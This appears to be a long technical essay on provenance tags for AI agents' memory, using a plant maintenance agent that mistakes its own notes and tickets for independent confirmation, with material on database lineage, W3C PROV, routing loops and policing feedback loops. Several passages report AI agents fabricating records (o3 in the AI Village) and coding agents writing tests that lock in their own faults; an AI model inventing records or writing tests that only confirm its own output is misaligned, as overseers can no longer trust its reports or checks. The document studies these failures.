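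The two studies reach different results largely because their checks compare a record with different things. In the revenue experiment, the majority was mostly planted errors and the model's own copies of them, so agreement with it showed only that the error had already spread. The reviewers in the other study had the rules and the tools' responses, which a stored lesson could not alter. The studies also differ in other ways, and neither ran the same check against both references. Zhu and colleagues used several models, checked advice instead of facts, and froze the store before testing it, so they did not observe how errors build up over long use.

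### A check against the source

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) falls between these two designs. A model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports a proposed fact, and the fact enters the store if the average is at least 0.7. Rating ten times instead of once improved precision by at most about two percentage points, as one would expect if a model repeats its own mistakes.

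In tests where half of the facts were false, the check cut the false share of admitted facts from 50% to 1.2% on short synthetic texts, but only to 34.1% and 36.7% on two collections of real conversations. Other models did better, and the best cut the share to about 19% on one of the collections.

The published results let us work out the likelihood ratio of a pass on each check.

| Check | What it compares the record with | True records admitted | False records admitted | Likelihood ratio |
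|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority check, store 90% false | The retrieved records | None | All that repeat the planted error | 0 |
| ConsistencyGate, synthetic texts | The source text | 100% | 1% | 82 |
| ConsistencyGate, first set of conversations | A store that includes the correct facts | 58% | 30% | 1.9 |
| ConsistencyGate, second set of conversations | A store that includes the correct facts | 93% | 54% | 1.7 |
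| Execute-Distill-Verify | Attempts, rules and tool feedback | 82% | 12% | 6.8 |

The table shows that passing a check can be weak evidence that a record is true. In the first set of conversations, a record with a 50% chance of being true beforehand would have only a 66% chance after passing. The table doesn't rank the methods, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

The conversation tests also gave the check an advantage that an agent would lack, because Zhang and Li put the correct facts into the store before the check searched it for support. The tests therefore measured agreement with a store that already held the correct facts. They don't show how the check would perform in a store full of the agent's own errors, where it might well fail as the majority check did.

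Even a reliable check of a stored entry against its source will not catch an error in the source. The agent that stored a denial that Claude Mythos existed got it from another model's false answer. The stored rows reported that answer accurately, so ConsistencyGate would probably have admitted them. Similarly, comparing the note "pump 3 leaks" with the sensor's log would not show whether the sensor was right.

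### Stores that overwrite

The revenue experiment depends on the store keeping every record. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that replaces old ones instead. It has four slots for each task, two for successful attempts and two for failed ones. In each pair, one slot keeps the best evidence so far and the other follows recent changes. New experience updates or replaces a slot's contents, so the store for a task never grows.

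They derive a limit on how much of such a store can be bad in the long run. Suppose a good slot turns bad with a probability of at most p per step, and a bad slot becomes good again with a probability of at least q. The share of bad slots settles where as many turn bad as recover, which gives

long-run bad share ≤ p / (p + q)

If p is 5% and q is 20%, on average at most 0.8 of the four slots, or a fifth, are bad. An append-only store has no comparable balance, because a bad record can never be corrected or removed.

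Yang and colleagues use "bad" to mean memories that get credit for a success they did not help bring about. If an agent reads two notes and completes its task because of one of them, the other gains credit too and becomes more likely to be read again. Repeated trials make the estimate of a note's usefulness more precise but do not remove this bias. When the researchers made the agent try its neglected notes more often, its performance fell.

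The formula could also apply to false facts, but only if something outside the store corrects them. In the revenue experiment, when all eight records were false, every model answered wrongly every time. If an overwriting store became entirely false, q would then be zero and the limit would be 100%. Yang and colleagues' agent gets its corrections from learning whether each task succeeded. An agent that only rereads its notes has no such signal. Overwriting could also destroy the last true record, which an append-only store would keep.

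An agent can also avoid storing its conclusions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a store that holds only past tasks, the agent's actions, what it observed and how each task ended, with no rules inferred from them. According to Zhu and colleagues, the agent writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it after use. If the maintenance agent used such a store, on Thursday it would find Monday's signal and a record that it had filed a ticket. It would have to interpret them again, which takes more computation and gives it another chance to misread the log, but it would have no stored conclusion to mistake for a second report.

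## What a provenance tag records

On Thursday, the maintenance agent needs a record that it filed the repair ticket itself and based it on Monday's signal. Neither fact appears in the ticket's text, so the agent or its software has to record both when the agent writes the ticket.

### The fields of a tag

Wang and colleagues want every memory to carry its date, supporting evidence, source type, author, confidence and update history, along with the operation that produced it. If an agent has to recognize its own work, the author field should name the session as well as the agent, and the tag should also include the channel through which the record arrives and any check against the world. The tags at the plant would look like this.

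| Field | Signal | Note | Summary | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and instance | Leak sensor, pump 3 | Maintenance agent, Monday session | Maintenance agent, Tuesday session | Maintenance agent, Wednesday session |
| Channel | Sensor feed | Notes file | Notes file | Maintenance system |
| Time of observation | Monday | Monday | Monday | Monday |
| Time of writing | Monday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
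| Inputs | None | Signal | Note | Summary |
| Transformation | None | Interpretation | Summarizing | Rewriting as a request |
| Check against the world | Is itself an observation | None | None | None |
| Root observations | Itself | Signal | Signal | Signal |

A provenance tag records the channel a record arrived through, its author, and the inputs it was based on. The channel alone would mislead an agent, because its own tickets and tickets from staff arrive through the same system. The author field tells them apart, but it doesn't show how much evidence the records contain. An agent is the author of three notes whether it wrote them from three separate sensors or copied one signal three times, and only the inputs distinguish these cases. The inputs also show when a scheduling agent has copied the same signal under its own name.

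The tag records the session so that a reader can find the log of what the writer could see. OpenLineage, a standard for data pipelines, has a similar field. According to its *Run Facets*, every run of a job gets its own identifier, so a reader can tell Tuesday's run from Wednesday's.

A bare "verified" in the check field wouldn't show whether the check added a new observation. If a technician inspects pump 3 on Tuesday, the inspection is a new root observation, and later records should list it as an input. An agent that rereads the sensor log has only checked whether it read the log correctly the first time.

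The confidence field is safer as a likelihood ratio than as a probability. Monday's 80% combines the sensor's evidence with the agent's assumption that a leak had a 50% chance. Suppose an engineer later finds that only one such pump in ten leaks. The agent can calculate the new probability, 31%, from a stored ratio of 4 but not from the 80% alone.

### Provenance in databases

Database researchers had an easier version of this problem, because a database performs a known operation at each step. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query's result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists, and where-provenance is the place from which the database copied the content.

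*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for agencies with boat tours returns BayTours and its phone number. BayTours runs two boat tours and would still appear in the result if it cancelled one of them. The why-provenance therefore contains two sets of rows, each sufficient for the result: the agency's row with the Santa Cruz tour, or the same row with the Monterey tour. The where-provenance of the phone number is the cell in the agency's row that the number was copied from.

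Why-provenance matters more than where-provenance for judging evidence, because a source can determine whether the agent files a ticket even if none of the source's text appears in the ticket. Searching for matching text would miss such a source.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents the provenance of a query result as a polynomial. The database gives each input a label, multiplies the labels of inputs used together, and adds the products for alternative ways to produce the result. In the paper's example, one result has the provenance 2s² + rs, which means the query can produce it in two ways that use s twice and one way that uses r and s. Another result has the provenance 2r² + rs. A flat list of sources would show r and s for both results, but the polynomials also show what remains if r turns out to be unreliable. Setting r to zero leaves 2s² for the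 first result and nothing for the second.

The same method can expose a shared root at the plant. Suppose the agent may shut down a pump only if two records report a leak, and it finds the summary and the ticket. Both have the provenance s, Monday's signal. The decision uses them together, so its provenance is

s × s = s²

The exponent shows that one observation has filled both places. If a technician had looked at the pump and filed the ticket, with the inspection labeled t, the result would be s × t, and the rule would be satisfied. A technician might also have read the agent's summary and heard the pump dripping, and have been ready to file the ticket on either ground. That ticket has the provenance s + t, and the decision has

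s × (s + t) = s² + st

The term st shows that two separate observations support the shutdown, even though the summary and the ticket share a root.

If the agent accepts a leak when any of its three written records reports one, the provenance is 3s. The 3 counts the routes from the signal s to the conclusion, so an agent that treated it as three observations would be double counting. If the agent copies a claim from its notes into a summary and later back into its notes, the claim rests on either the signal or itself, so its provenance is the infinite sum s + s + s + …. Green and colleagues use infinite series for such cases. An agent can avoid these loops by saving each version as a new record, so that no record is its own ancestor.

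Building these polynomials requires knowing whether a step used its inputs together or as alternatives. A database can get this from the query. But when a language model reads a summary and a repair manual and then writes a ticket, its output doesn't show whether it needed both sources or could have relied on either one. The basic method also doesn't cover conclusions drawn from the absence of something, such as "no other pump is leaking".

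### The pump example in W3C PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or running software.

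In PROV's notation, with a dash for a time left out, the plant's records look like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(signal, leak_sensor)

used(write_note, signal, -)
wasGeneratedBy(note, write_note, -)
wasDerivedFrom(note, signal)
wasAttributedTo(note, maintenance_agent)

used(summarize, note, -)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarize, -)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, note)
wasAttributedTo(summary, maintenance_agent)

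used(file_ticket, summary, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, file_ticket, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ticket, summary)
wasAttributedTo(ticket, maintenance_agent)
```

PROV has no relation for independence, but a short program can work out whether two items are independent by following their wasDerivedFrom links back to where they end. The links from the ticket and the summary both end at the signal, so the two are not independent. The wasAttributedTo links show that the agent wrote both the ticket and the summary.

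The program can go wrong where a link is missing. PROV makes most details optional, so an entity with no recorded source may be an observation or a record whose source nobody wrote down. If the agent didn't record the link from the ticket to the summary, the ticket would look like a root observation. A developer therefore has to explicitly mark real observations. The program can then return one of three answers: the records share a root, they have separate roots, or the lineage is too incomplete to tell.

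An activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. W3C's PROV documentation gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. PROV leaves it to others to decide when a derivation holds, which is the hard part when a language model produces the output.

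PROV also has a primary-source relation, which links a later work to something made by a witness with direct knowledge. W3C's example is Charles Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's march on Moscow, which probably drew on the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army. The plant could use this relation to link the ticket directly to Monday's signal, so that the link would survive if someone deleted the note and the summary.

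PROV needs another addition to handle outdated records. Invalidating an entity in PROV ends its existence or makes it unavailable, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a memory store needs to keep the record and mark it as no longer usable as evidence. After a technician replaces the seal, for example, Monday's note should remain in the store as history, but the agent shouldn't act on it.

### Data pipelines and media files

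OpenLineage records which datasets a job read and wrote, and when it ran. Dublin Core describes its main parts as datasets, jobs and runs, with extra metadata in attachments called facets. The project is active. It released version 1.52.0 on 23 July 2026 (OpenLineage, 2026), and Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data jobs, released three versions of its own OpenLineage component between 11 May and 7 June (Apache Airflow, 2026).

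By default, the standard treats every input of a job as a source of every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, describes a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D. A feeds only C, and B feeds only D, but a reader of the log would also infer false links from A to D and from B to C. The paper proposes facets, still experimental, that let a job record which input feeds which output.

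A false link makes an agent discount real evidence, and a missing link makes it count the same evidence twice. OpenLineage's July release fixed a missing link. Earlier, OpenLineage left a table out of the lineage if a query used it only to decide which rows to keep. Such a table affects the result without adding content to it, so it belongs to the why-provenance, not the where-provenance.

The maintenance agent could use OpenLineage to see that two reports came from the same sensor table. From that alone, the agent couldn't tell whether the reports used the same reading or two readings taken a week apart. To judge whether they were independent, it would also need an identifier for each reading and an author for each record.

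Content Credentials do a similar job for photographs, video and other media. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software or a camera attaches a signed manifest, which can list the tool that made the file, any earlier files used in it ("ingredients") and later edits. OpenAI attaches these credentials to images from its generators, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach them to photographs.

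If the agent received two cropped pictures of pump 3, their ingredient lists could show that both came from one photograph. But the agent needs to compare claims, and the credentials only describe files. The photograph's manifest doesn't cover a note describing the photograph unless the agent records the photograph as an input. Two photographs taken a second apart would have separate manifests, even though the same stain could look like a leak in both.

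### Recording what an agent did

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended PROV to cover AI agents by adding types for prompts, model calls, responses and uses of tools. A developer adds one line of code to each tool and wraps the model in a recorder, and the software then saves the inputs and outputs of both.

One design is built around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, sensors measure the part, a physics model predicts the effect of possible settings, and a program scores them. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses a setting. The agent also reads its previous decision, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake could affect many later ones.

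In the example queries, a user can trace a decision back through the scores and the previous decision to the sensor data, or follow the effects of a faulty decision forward. These queries could also show how much data two decisions share. If each decision uses the previous one and one new set of measurements, the decision for layer 5 depends on five sets, and the decision for layer 6 depends on those five and one more. An agent would be wrong to count the two decisions as independent, since they share five sets, or to dismiss the later one as a copy, since it adds a sixth.

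Souza and colleagues ran the queries only as a demonstration, on a workflow that imitated the real one, while the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't measure how often the recorded links were right. The first version saved only the agent's name and identifier, so a developer who wanted to compare sessions would need to add the model's version and a session number. The graph shows that the agent read its previous decision, but not whether that decision changed anything.

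Wang and colleagues sort provenance links by how they are established. The software that runs an agent can record directly that a model call read a document or produced a note. Whether the document affected the result must be inferred, and someone can test that inference by rerunning the step without the document. A model can also declare its sources, for example by adding a citation, but it may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Wang and colleagues call declared links the weakest kind. Even a more detailed log can't show whether a document affected the result, so they advise developers to log each step and use the rest of the budget for reruns and human judgments of whether the evidence supports the claims.

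Rerunning a session without one record can miss that record's influence if the context contains another record with the same root. Suppose Wednesday's session had both the note and the summary in its context when it filed the ticket. If a developer removes only the note, the agent still files the ticket because of the summary, and vice versa. Each test would suggest that the removed record didn't matter. The developer therefore has to remove all records with the same root at once, which requires already knowing their lineage.

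The survey covers 71 works and found little of this in use. All seven memory systems it compares record at least some information about how items enter the store and how the agent retrieves them. None fully supports handling conflicts or checking a memory against its evidence. The systems that support both operate outside the memory and track how information flows through a run. They can show how a memory affected today's session but don't keep the memory's history, which the maintenance agent needs on Thursday. The survey covers only a selection of systems, so others may do better.

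### A memory system with tags built in

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that attaches a tag to every stored item. The tag records one of five origins (SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL), a creation time that can't be changed, and a pointer to the evidence. The pointer may pass through summaries, but it must end at raw material such as a conversation turn or a file. When an item is corrected, the system keeps the old version.

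The system keeps a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated notes. For each question that needs memory, it searches all three at once and merges the results. Under a rule called the citation lock, an answer may cite only items the model opened during the search, and every claim must have support from at least one cited item. If the model can't meet the rule, it should decline to answer.

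A program can check whether the model opened an item, but the model must judge whether the item supports the claim, and it can judge wrongly. Zhu and Wu's claim that the lock makes fabrication structurally impossible is therefore too strong. The lock also doesn't stop the model from citing a false record. For example, the agent that had stored three denials that Claude Mythos existed could have opened and cited all three.

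The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, and 93.6% on LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions about very long conversations. Zhu and Wu list 94.87% and 92.5% as the best earlier results. The LongMemEval lead is 0.73 points, or about four questions, in a single run, and chance alone would typically move such a score by 0.9 points. The other teams also tested their systems under different conditions.

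GPT-5.5, the best model on LongMemEval, cost about 3.5 cents per question and typically took 16 seconds. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a fifth of a cent per question, but its score was lower, at 92.2%. Zhu and Wu take the small differences between models as a sign that memory determines quality. But scores on LoCoMo ranged from 81.1% to 93.6%, so the model clearly mattered there.

None of these figures measures what the tags contribute. The only component tested separately was search. One model's LongMemEval score fell from 95.2% to 94% with search by meaning alone, and to 93.4% with keyword search alone. Zhu and Wu plan to test other components later. The benchmark questions are also about what people said and when, and don't test whether an agent mistakes its own conclusion for a second source.

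The tags only partly prevent the system from counting one source as several. INFER marks an inference, and the evidence pointers could show that two items come from the same conversation. But none of the five origins identifies the agent as the author, and the published procedure doesn't compare pointers when it merges the three searches. One remark could therefore appear in the timeline, the graph and the notes, and come back as three cited answers. To judge independence, the system would need to add an author field and compare the items' original sources before it calculates its combined confidence.

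### What tagging costs

Identifiers take up little space. Zhu and Wu store a list of 3,072 numbers for each item so that the agent can search by meaning, which takes about 12 kilobytes at the usual four bytes per number. The same space would hold more than 750 root identifiers of 16 bytes each. Full logs take up much more, because an agent usually sends its history to the model again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 50 steps produce 50,000 tokens of new text, but the prompts total 1.275 million. A system that saves every prompt in full stores about 25 times as much text as one that saves each piece once and refers to it afterwards.

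More detailed tags take more work to produce as well as more storage. The note "pump 3 leaks, probably a failed seal" contains a sensor report and a guess, and one tag can't describe both accurately. Tagging each claim separately would solve this, but it requires splitting the text and matching each part to its evidence. If a model does that work, the tags will include its mistakes.

Tags can also reveal private information. According to Wang and colleagues, traces may contain confidential documents, passwords and personal data, so developers need limits on what they keep and who can read it. Opaque identifiers would let a reader see that two claims have the same root without learning who or what it was, which outside readers of American intelligence reports can't do. But an identifier that appears on many records lets a reader group everything one informant said, and perhaps work out who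 the informant was.

The hardest problem to avoid comes from the shared context. When the agent summarizes its notes, the software can record that the model read 40 notes and wrote one summary, but not which notes it used. OpenLineage's default is the cautious choice of linking the summary to all 40, but such links soon stop being useful. Suppose a store begins with 100 root observations, and each new record links to 20 of them at random. A later record that links to 20 of those records will trace back to about 99 of the 100 roots. After two rounds, nearly every record seems to depend on everything, and the agent can no longer find two that are independent.

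Letting the model list its own sources produces shorter lists, but any source it leaves out can later be mistaken for independent confirmation of what it wrote. A developer can instead limit the model's input, for example by having it write the line about pump 3 in a separate call that contains only the records about pump 3. The log then has a short, complete list of the records the line could be based on. This method requires more calls, and the model might miss connections between pumps.

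A list of the agent's inputs leaves out what the model learned in training. The Pokémon agent got the idea of looking for Tea from training, so no log of its inputs would have shown where the idea came from. A tag can at least record that the agent wrote a claim without any input that supports it. An accurate tag for the AI Village's list of 93 people would have shown no root observations.

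## Own writes that return through outside systems

The tag on Wednesday's ticket helps on Thursday only if the plant's maintenance system keeps it. Such a system may have fields for title, description and priority but none for root observations. The ticket comes back the next morning through the same feed as the staff's reports, so if the tag was lost when the ticket was filed, the agent may mistake its own ticket for one of theirs.

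Engineers encountered this problem long ago in systems that forward, copy or answer messages automatically. A loop in such a system floods a network or mailbox, so people notice it sooner than they would notice an overconfident agent.

### How older systems mark their own writes

The internet consists of many separately run networks, each with its own number. Their routers use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and each network adds its number to an announcement before passing it on. The protocol's specification, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), has a router check the list of numbers in each announcement for its own network's number. If the number is there, the announcement has already passed through that network, and the router should ignore the route. Without this check, networks could send the same traffic in a loop.

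The receiving router checks each route for its own number and needs no other information to do so. An operator can configure the router to accept routes that contain this number, but Rekhter adds that the router still can't treat one as better than any other route.

Summarizing can remove the mark. Under the 2006 rules, a router that merged several routes into one could list all the contributing networks in an unordered set, which let each of them recognize its own route. *Deprecation of AS_SET and AS_CONFED_SET in BGP*, a later update by Kumari, Sriram and colleagues, bans these sets because they obscure where a route began and interfere with newer security checks. Without the set, a network may accept a summary of its own routes as new information. Under the update, the summarizing network should therefore send each contributor the others' individual routes instead of the summary, much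 as a station in belief propagation leaves out what its neighbor sent.

Databases that copy each other's changes can also form loops, because a row copied from the first database to the second gives the second a new change to send back. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, replication software can label the session that applies changes from elsewhere. According to PostgreSQL's *Replication Progress Tracking*, the database then tags every change from that session with its origin. The receiving database can request only changes with no origin, meaning local ones. PostgreSQL's developers added this setting in 2022 to prevent "infinite replication of the same data", according to PostgreSQL's *Allow users to skip logical replication of data having origin*. By default, though, the sender still passes on all changes, whatever their origin.

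The origin mark is lost when a table is first copied to a new subscriber. The subscriber reads the rows directly, and PostgreSQL's *CREATE SUBSCRIPTION* warns that it then can't determine their true origin. During ongoing replication, the database can skip data from other origins, as Kapila (2022) notes in *Raise a warning if there is a possibility of data from multiple*, the message that announced a warning for the first copy. For that copy, the user has to check the rows. An agent's store would have the same weakness if it kept the authorship of each note in a separate log and someone moved only the notes to a new system.

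The filter can also exclude too much. If database C requests only local changes from B, it misses the changes B received from A. Similarly, an agent that ignored everything relayed by another system would miss a technician's report that a scheduling agent passed on.

Email has a weaker mark, because the sender can leave it out or forge it. Two out-of-office programs can answer each other indefinitely. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, asks such programs to add a header field called Auto-Submitted to every reply, and not to answer a message if this field is set to anything but "no". Moore also recommends that a program not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven as the suggested default. This doesn't require the other side's cooperation, since the program only has to remember what it sent. If the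 other program never sets the field, the loop slows to about one exchange a week.

Moore also says that software should not rely on the word "Auto:" in a subject line, which is there for human readers. The words "filed by the maintenance agent" in a ticket's description would be similarly unreliable, because anyone can edit or copy them.

GitHub, a site where developers host code, uses a credential to mark a workflow's own writes. Workflows are automated jobs that run when something happens in a project, such as the arrival of new code, so a workflow that uploads code could start itself again. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that most actions a workflow performs with the project's built-in token don't start another workflow, except for events whose purpose is to start one. If a workflow uses this token to open or update a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the resulting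 checks wait until a person with write access approves them. If a developer gives the workflow a personal token instead, its writes no longer carry the mark, and they start further workflows without approval.

The maintenance agent could borrow all four ideas.

| Older system | The same idea at the plant | How the plant could lose the mark |
|---|---|---|
| BGP | The ticket lists the sessions and records behind it, and the agent looks for itself in the list | A summary of open tickets omits the list |
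| PostgreSQL | The maintenance system records the origin of each change, and the agent can ask for staff changes only | Someone exports the tickets without their history |
| Email | The agent ticks a box marked "created automatically" | The agent forgets, or the form has no such box |
| GitHub | The agent has its own account | The agent uses an engineer's account |

The separate account is probably the best of these, because the maintenance system applies the mark, so the agent can't forget to. If the agent files tickets through an engineer's account, they will later look to it like the engineer's own reports. Ward's agents made a similar mistake with a decision they found under his name.

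A router loses nothing by ignoring its own route, but an agent that ignores its own ticket may file a second one. It may also miss a comment that a technician added below its text, such as "confirmed, dripping from the seal". That comment is a new root observation inside an old record, so each entry in the ticket should have its own mark.

### Facts the agent caused

The effects of an agent's action can also return to it as facts about the world. If an agent closes the valve to pump 3 because it suspects a leak, it will then read zero flow, and the maintenance system will log the pump as out of service. The agent wrote neither item, so a filter on authorship would let both through. But with the valve closed, a zero reading is almost certain whether or not the pump leaks, so its likelihood ratio for a leak is about 1. The reading is a real observation, but it isn't evidence that the agent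 needed to close the valve.

The agent's action may also destroy the evidence of whether there was a leak. If the action cuts the pressure to a pump, the pump may stop dripping, and a technician who arrives on Friday could find a dry floor. The dry floor doesn't prove that the agent stopped a leak or that there never was one. The tag on such an observation should list the agent's recent actions on the same equipment, so that a later reader can consider whether the observation would have been different without them.

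### Looking where earlier findings point

An agent's actions also determine what it observes. If the agent keeps sending technicians to pump 3, they will find more faults there than at pumps that nobody inspects. Each fault is real and a person found it, so accurate tags on the reports would not reveal that pump 3 has more reported faults because the agent had it inspected more often.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same loop in police work. Programs such as PredPol use past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. Officers go there, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast.

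The model is an urn with red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day, the program draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same color. The share of red balls is the program's estimate of A's share of the crime.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the program eventually sends the officer only to B.

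"Eventually" can mean a long time. Ignoring chance, and starting with one ball of each color, A would still have about 22% of the balls when B had a million. Larger differences have an effect sooner. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, one of two paired districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share in the urn model rose to 100%.

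The remedy is to drop some of the records that the program's own choices produced. The more often the program sends officers to a neighborhood, the larger the share of the crimes found there that it ignores. Suppose both neighborhoods have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days the officer goes to A 90% of the time.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
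| Share of records dropped | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The remaining records correctly show equal crime in A and B. A less wasteful method, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, keeps every record and divides each count by the chance of a visit. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

Crimes that residents report need no such correction if the reports don't depend on where the officer went. Adding reported crimes to the data reduces the runaway effect but doesn't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district 59.9% of the patrols, still above the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues also applied their correction to the data going into PredPol, without changing the program. Its forecasts were still noisy, but they then varied around the correct ratio.

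To use this correction, the maintenance agent would have to log how likely it was to order each inspection, along with the result. But weighting can't help with a pump the agent never inspects. Reports from staff who happened to walk past are especially valuable because the agent didn't choose where they looked. The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes both follow the true crime rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call crucial. The correction may fail if patrols overlook more crime in one neighborhood than in another.

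PredPol's mathematics comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the explanation that the method works better for earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere", so an earthquake enters the data wherever it happens.

Later work suggests the loop is less regular than the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that the growth of bias varied with changes in newly discovered and reported crime. In most scenarios, PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average than the alternatives, but its bias also grew faster. Long-term density maps, which smooth past crimes into a map of risk, amplified bias much more slowly.

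A broader theory covers any forecast that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses D(θ) for the distribution of data a model encounters after it is deployed with settings θ. Settings that were best for the old data may not be best for D(θ). Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, identify a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the model's predictions match the sample it learns from but not the wider population. At the plant, the inspected pumps might keep matching the agent's forecast while faults develop in the rest.

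### Tests that coding agents write

A software test runs some code and compares the result with an expected value. When a coding agent writes the test, the record of that test has a mixed origin. The code's result is an observation, but the expected value may be the agent's own assumption.

Suppose an agent writes a function to convert liters per minute to liters per hour, but multiplies by 6 instead of 60. It runs the function on 2, gets 12, and writes a test that expects 12. The test passes until someone corrects the function, which then returns 120. The test now fails because it expects the agent's old wrong answer, but the failure looks like a sign that the correction broke something.

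Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such a test fault-enforcing. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, they measured how often language models write one. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and some other test could catch. They gave a model the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. The model then wrote a test and had up to six turns to make it pass.

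Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others didn't distinguish the faulty code from the correct code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them, but test generators usually repair or discard a test that fails on the code they are given, so in practice the tests that revealed a fault would have been lost. With such a generator, every accepted test passes when the agent writes it, whether the code is right or wrong. That first pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the code's correctness, though the test can still detect later changes.

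After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced faults still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers let faults accumulate in SciPy, 20 of an average of 23 still had a test enforcing them at the end. Across the three projects, developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults. The faults were artificial, and the researchers assumed that developers accepted every test without checking it, so careful teams should do better.

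An agent can avoid copying the fault by taking the expected value from a source other than the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) has a model derive it from the task description, because models given faulty code tend to produce expected values that match what the code does. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models write checks for ten real bugs, each from a requirement alone. The checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, but their quality varied widely between bugs and models. The requirements came from comparing each buggy program with its corrected version, so they may have been clearer than those an agent usually gets.

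Many tests that agents write themselves are wrong, even with better methods. *REAgent* (2026) counts a test meant to reproduce a bug as correct if it reproduces the bug and then passes once the developers' official fix is applied. Other tests must pass both before and after the fix. By this standard, 13% of tests were correct with plain prompting, and 23% to 46% were correct with the paper's own method.

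Self-written tests also seem to contribute little to an agent's success. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 attempts to solve real software issues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Instructions to write more or fewer test files changed the number of issues each of four models solved by at most 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant differences. The study could have missed a small benefit, and an agent can test code without creating a file.

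The same study found that the test files contained more print statements than assertions. A printed value shows what the code does, and the agent adds its own opinion only when it states what the value should be. A tag on a test should therefore record where the expected value came from, such as a specification, a person or the code's own output. Passing tests are much stronger evidence if the expected values came from a specification.

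### When no tag survives

If the ticket comes back without any mark, the agent's best fallback is a log of its own writes. When the agent files a ticket, the maintenance system normally returns a ticket number. The agent's software can save this number with the session and the root observations, and look it up on Thursday. The lookup works even if someone reworded the ticket, but fails if someone copied the text into a new ticket.

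A content hash, or digital fingerprint, can find an exact copy of a ticket under a new number, but it fails if a single character changes. Hashing every run of five consecutive words tolerates small edits. A 40-word ticket contains 36 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, leaving 86% intact. A complete paraphrase would leave almost none of the runs intact.

Matching text can also produce false positives. A technician who sees the leak may write the same words, "pump 3 leaks", and an agent that treated every match as its own write would discard a real second observation. The agent's software should create the hashes and the log, because a model may invent them, as o3 did in the AI Village.

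A watermark lets a detector recognize the agent's text without a log of what the agent wrote. In one common design, the generator uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token and favors the tokens in one half. Ordinary text uses favored tokens about half the time. If watermarked text uses them, say, 70% of the time, a detector can flag any text that contains more than a chosen number of them.

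| Length of text | Favored tokens needed | Watermarked texts caught | Other texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 18 | 51% | 2.2% |
| 100 tokens | 60 | 99% | 2.8% |

A watermark is hard to detect in a short ticket, and almost impossible to detect in a note as short as "pump 3 leaks". Rewriting the text with another model can also remove the watermark. A watermark of this kind identifies the model that generated the text, not the agent that used the model. If a technician inspects the pump and uses the same model to write up the findings, the detector may flag a genuine report.

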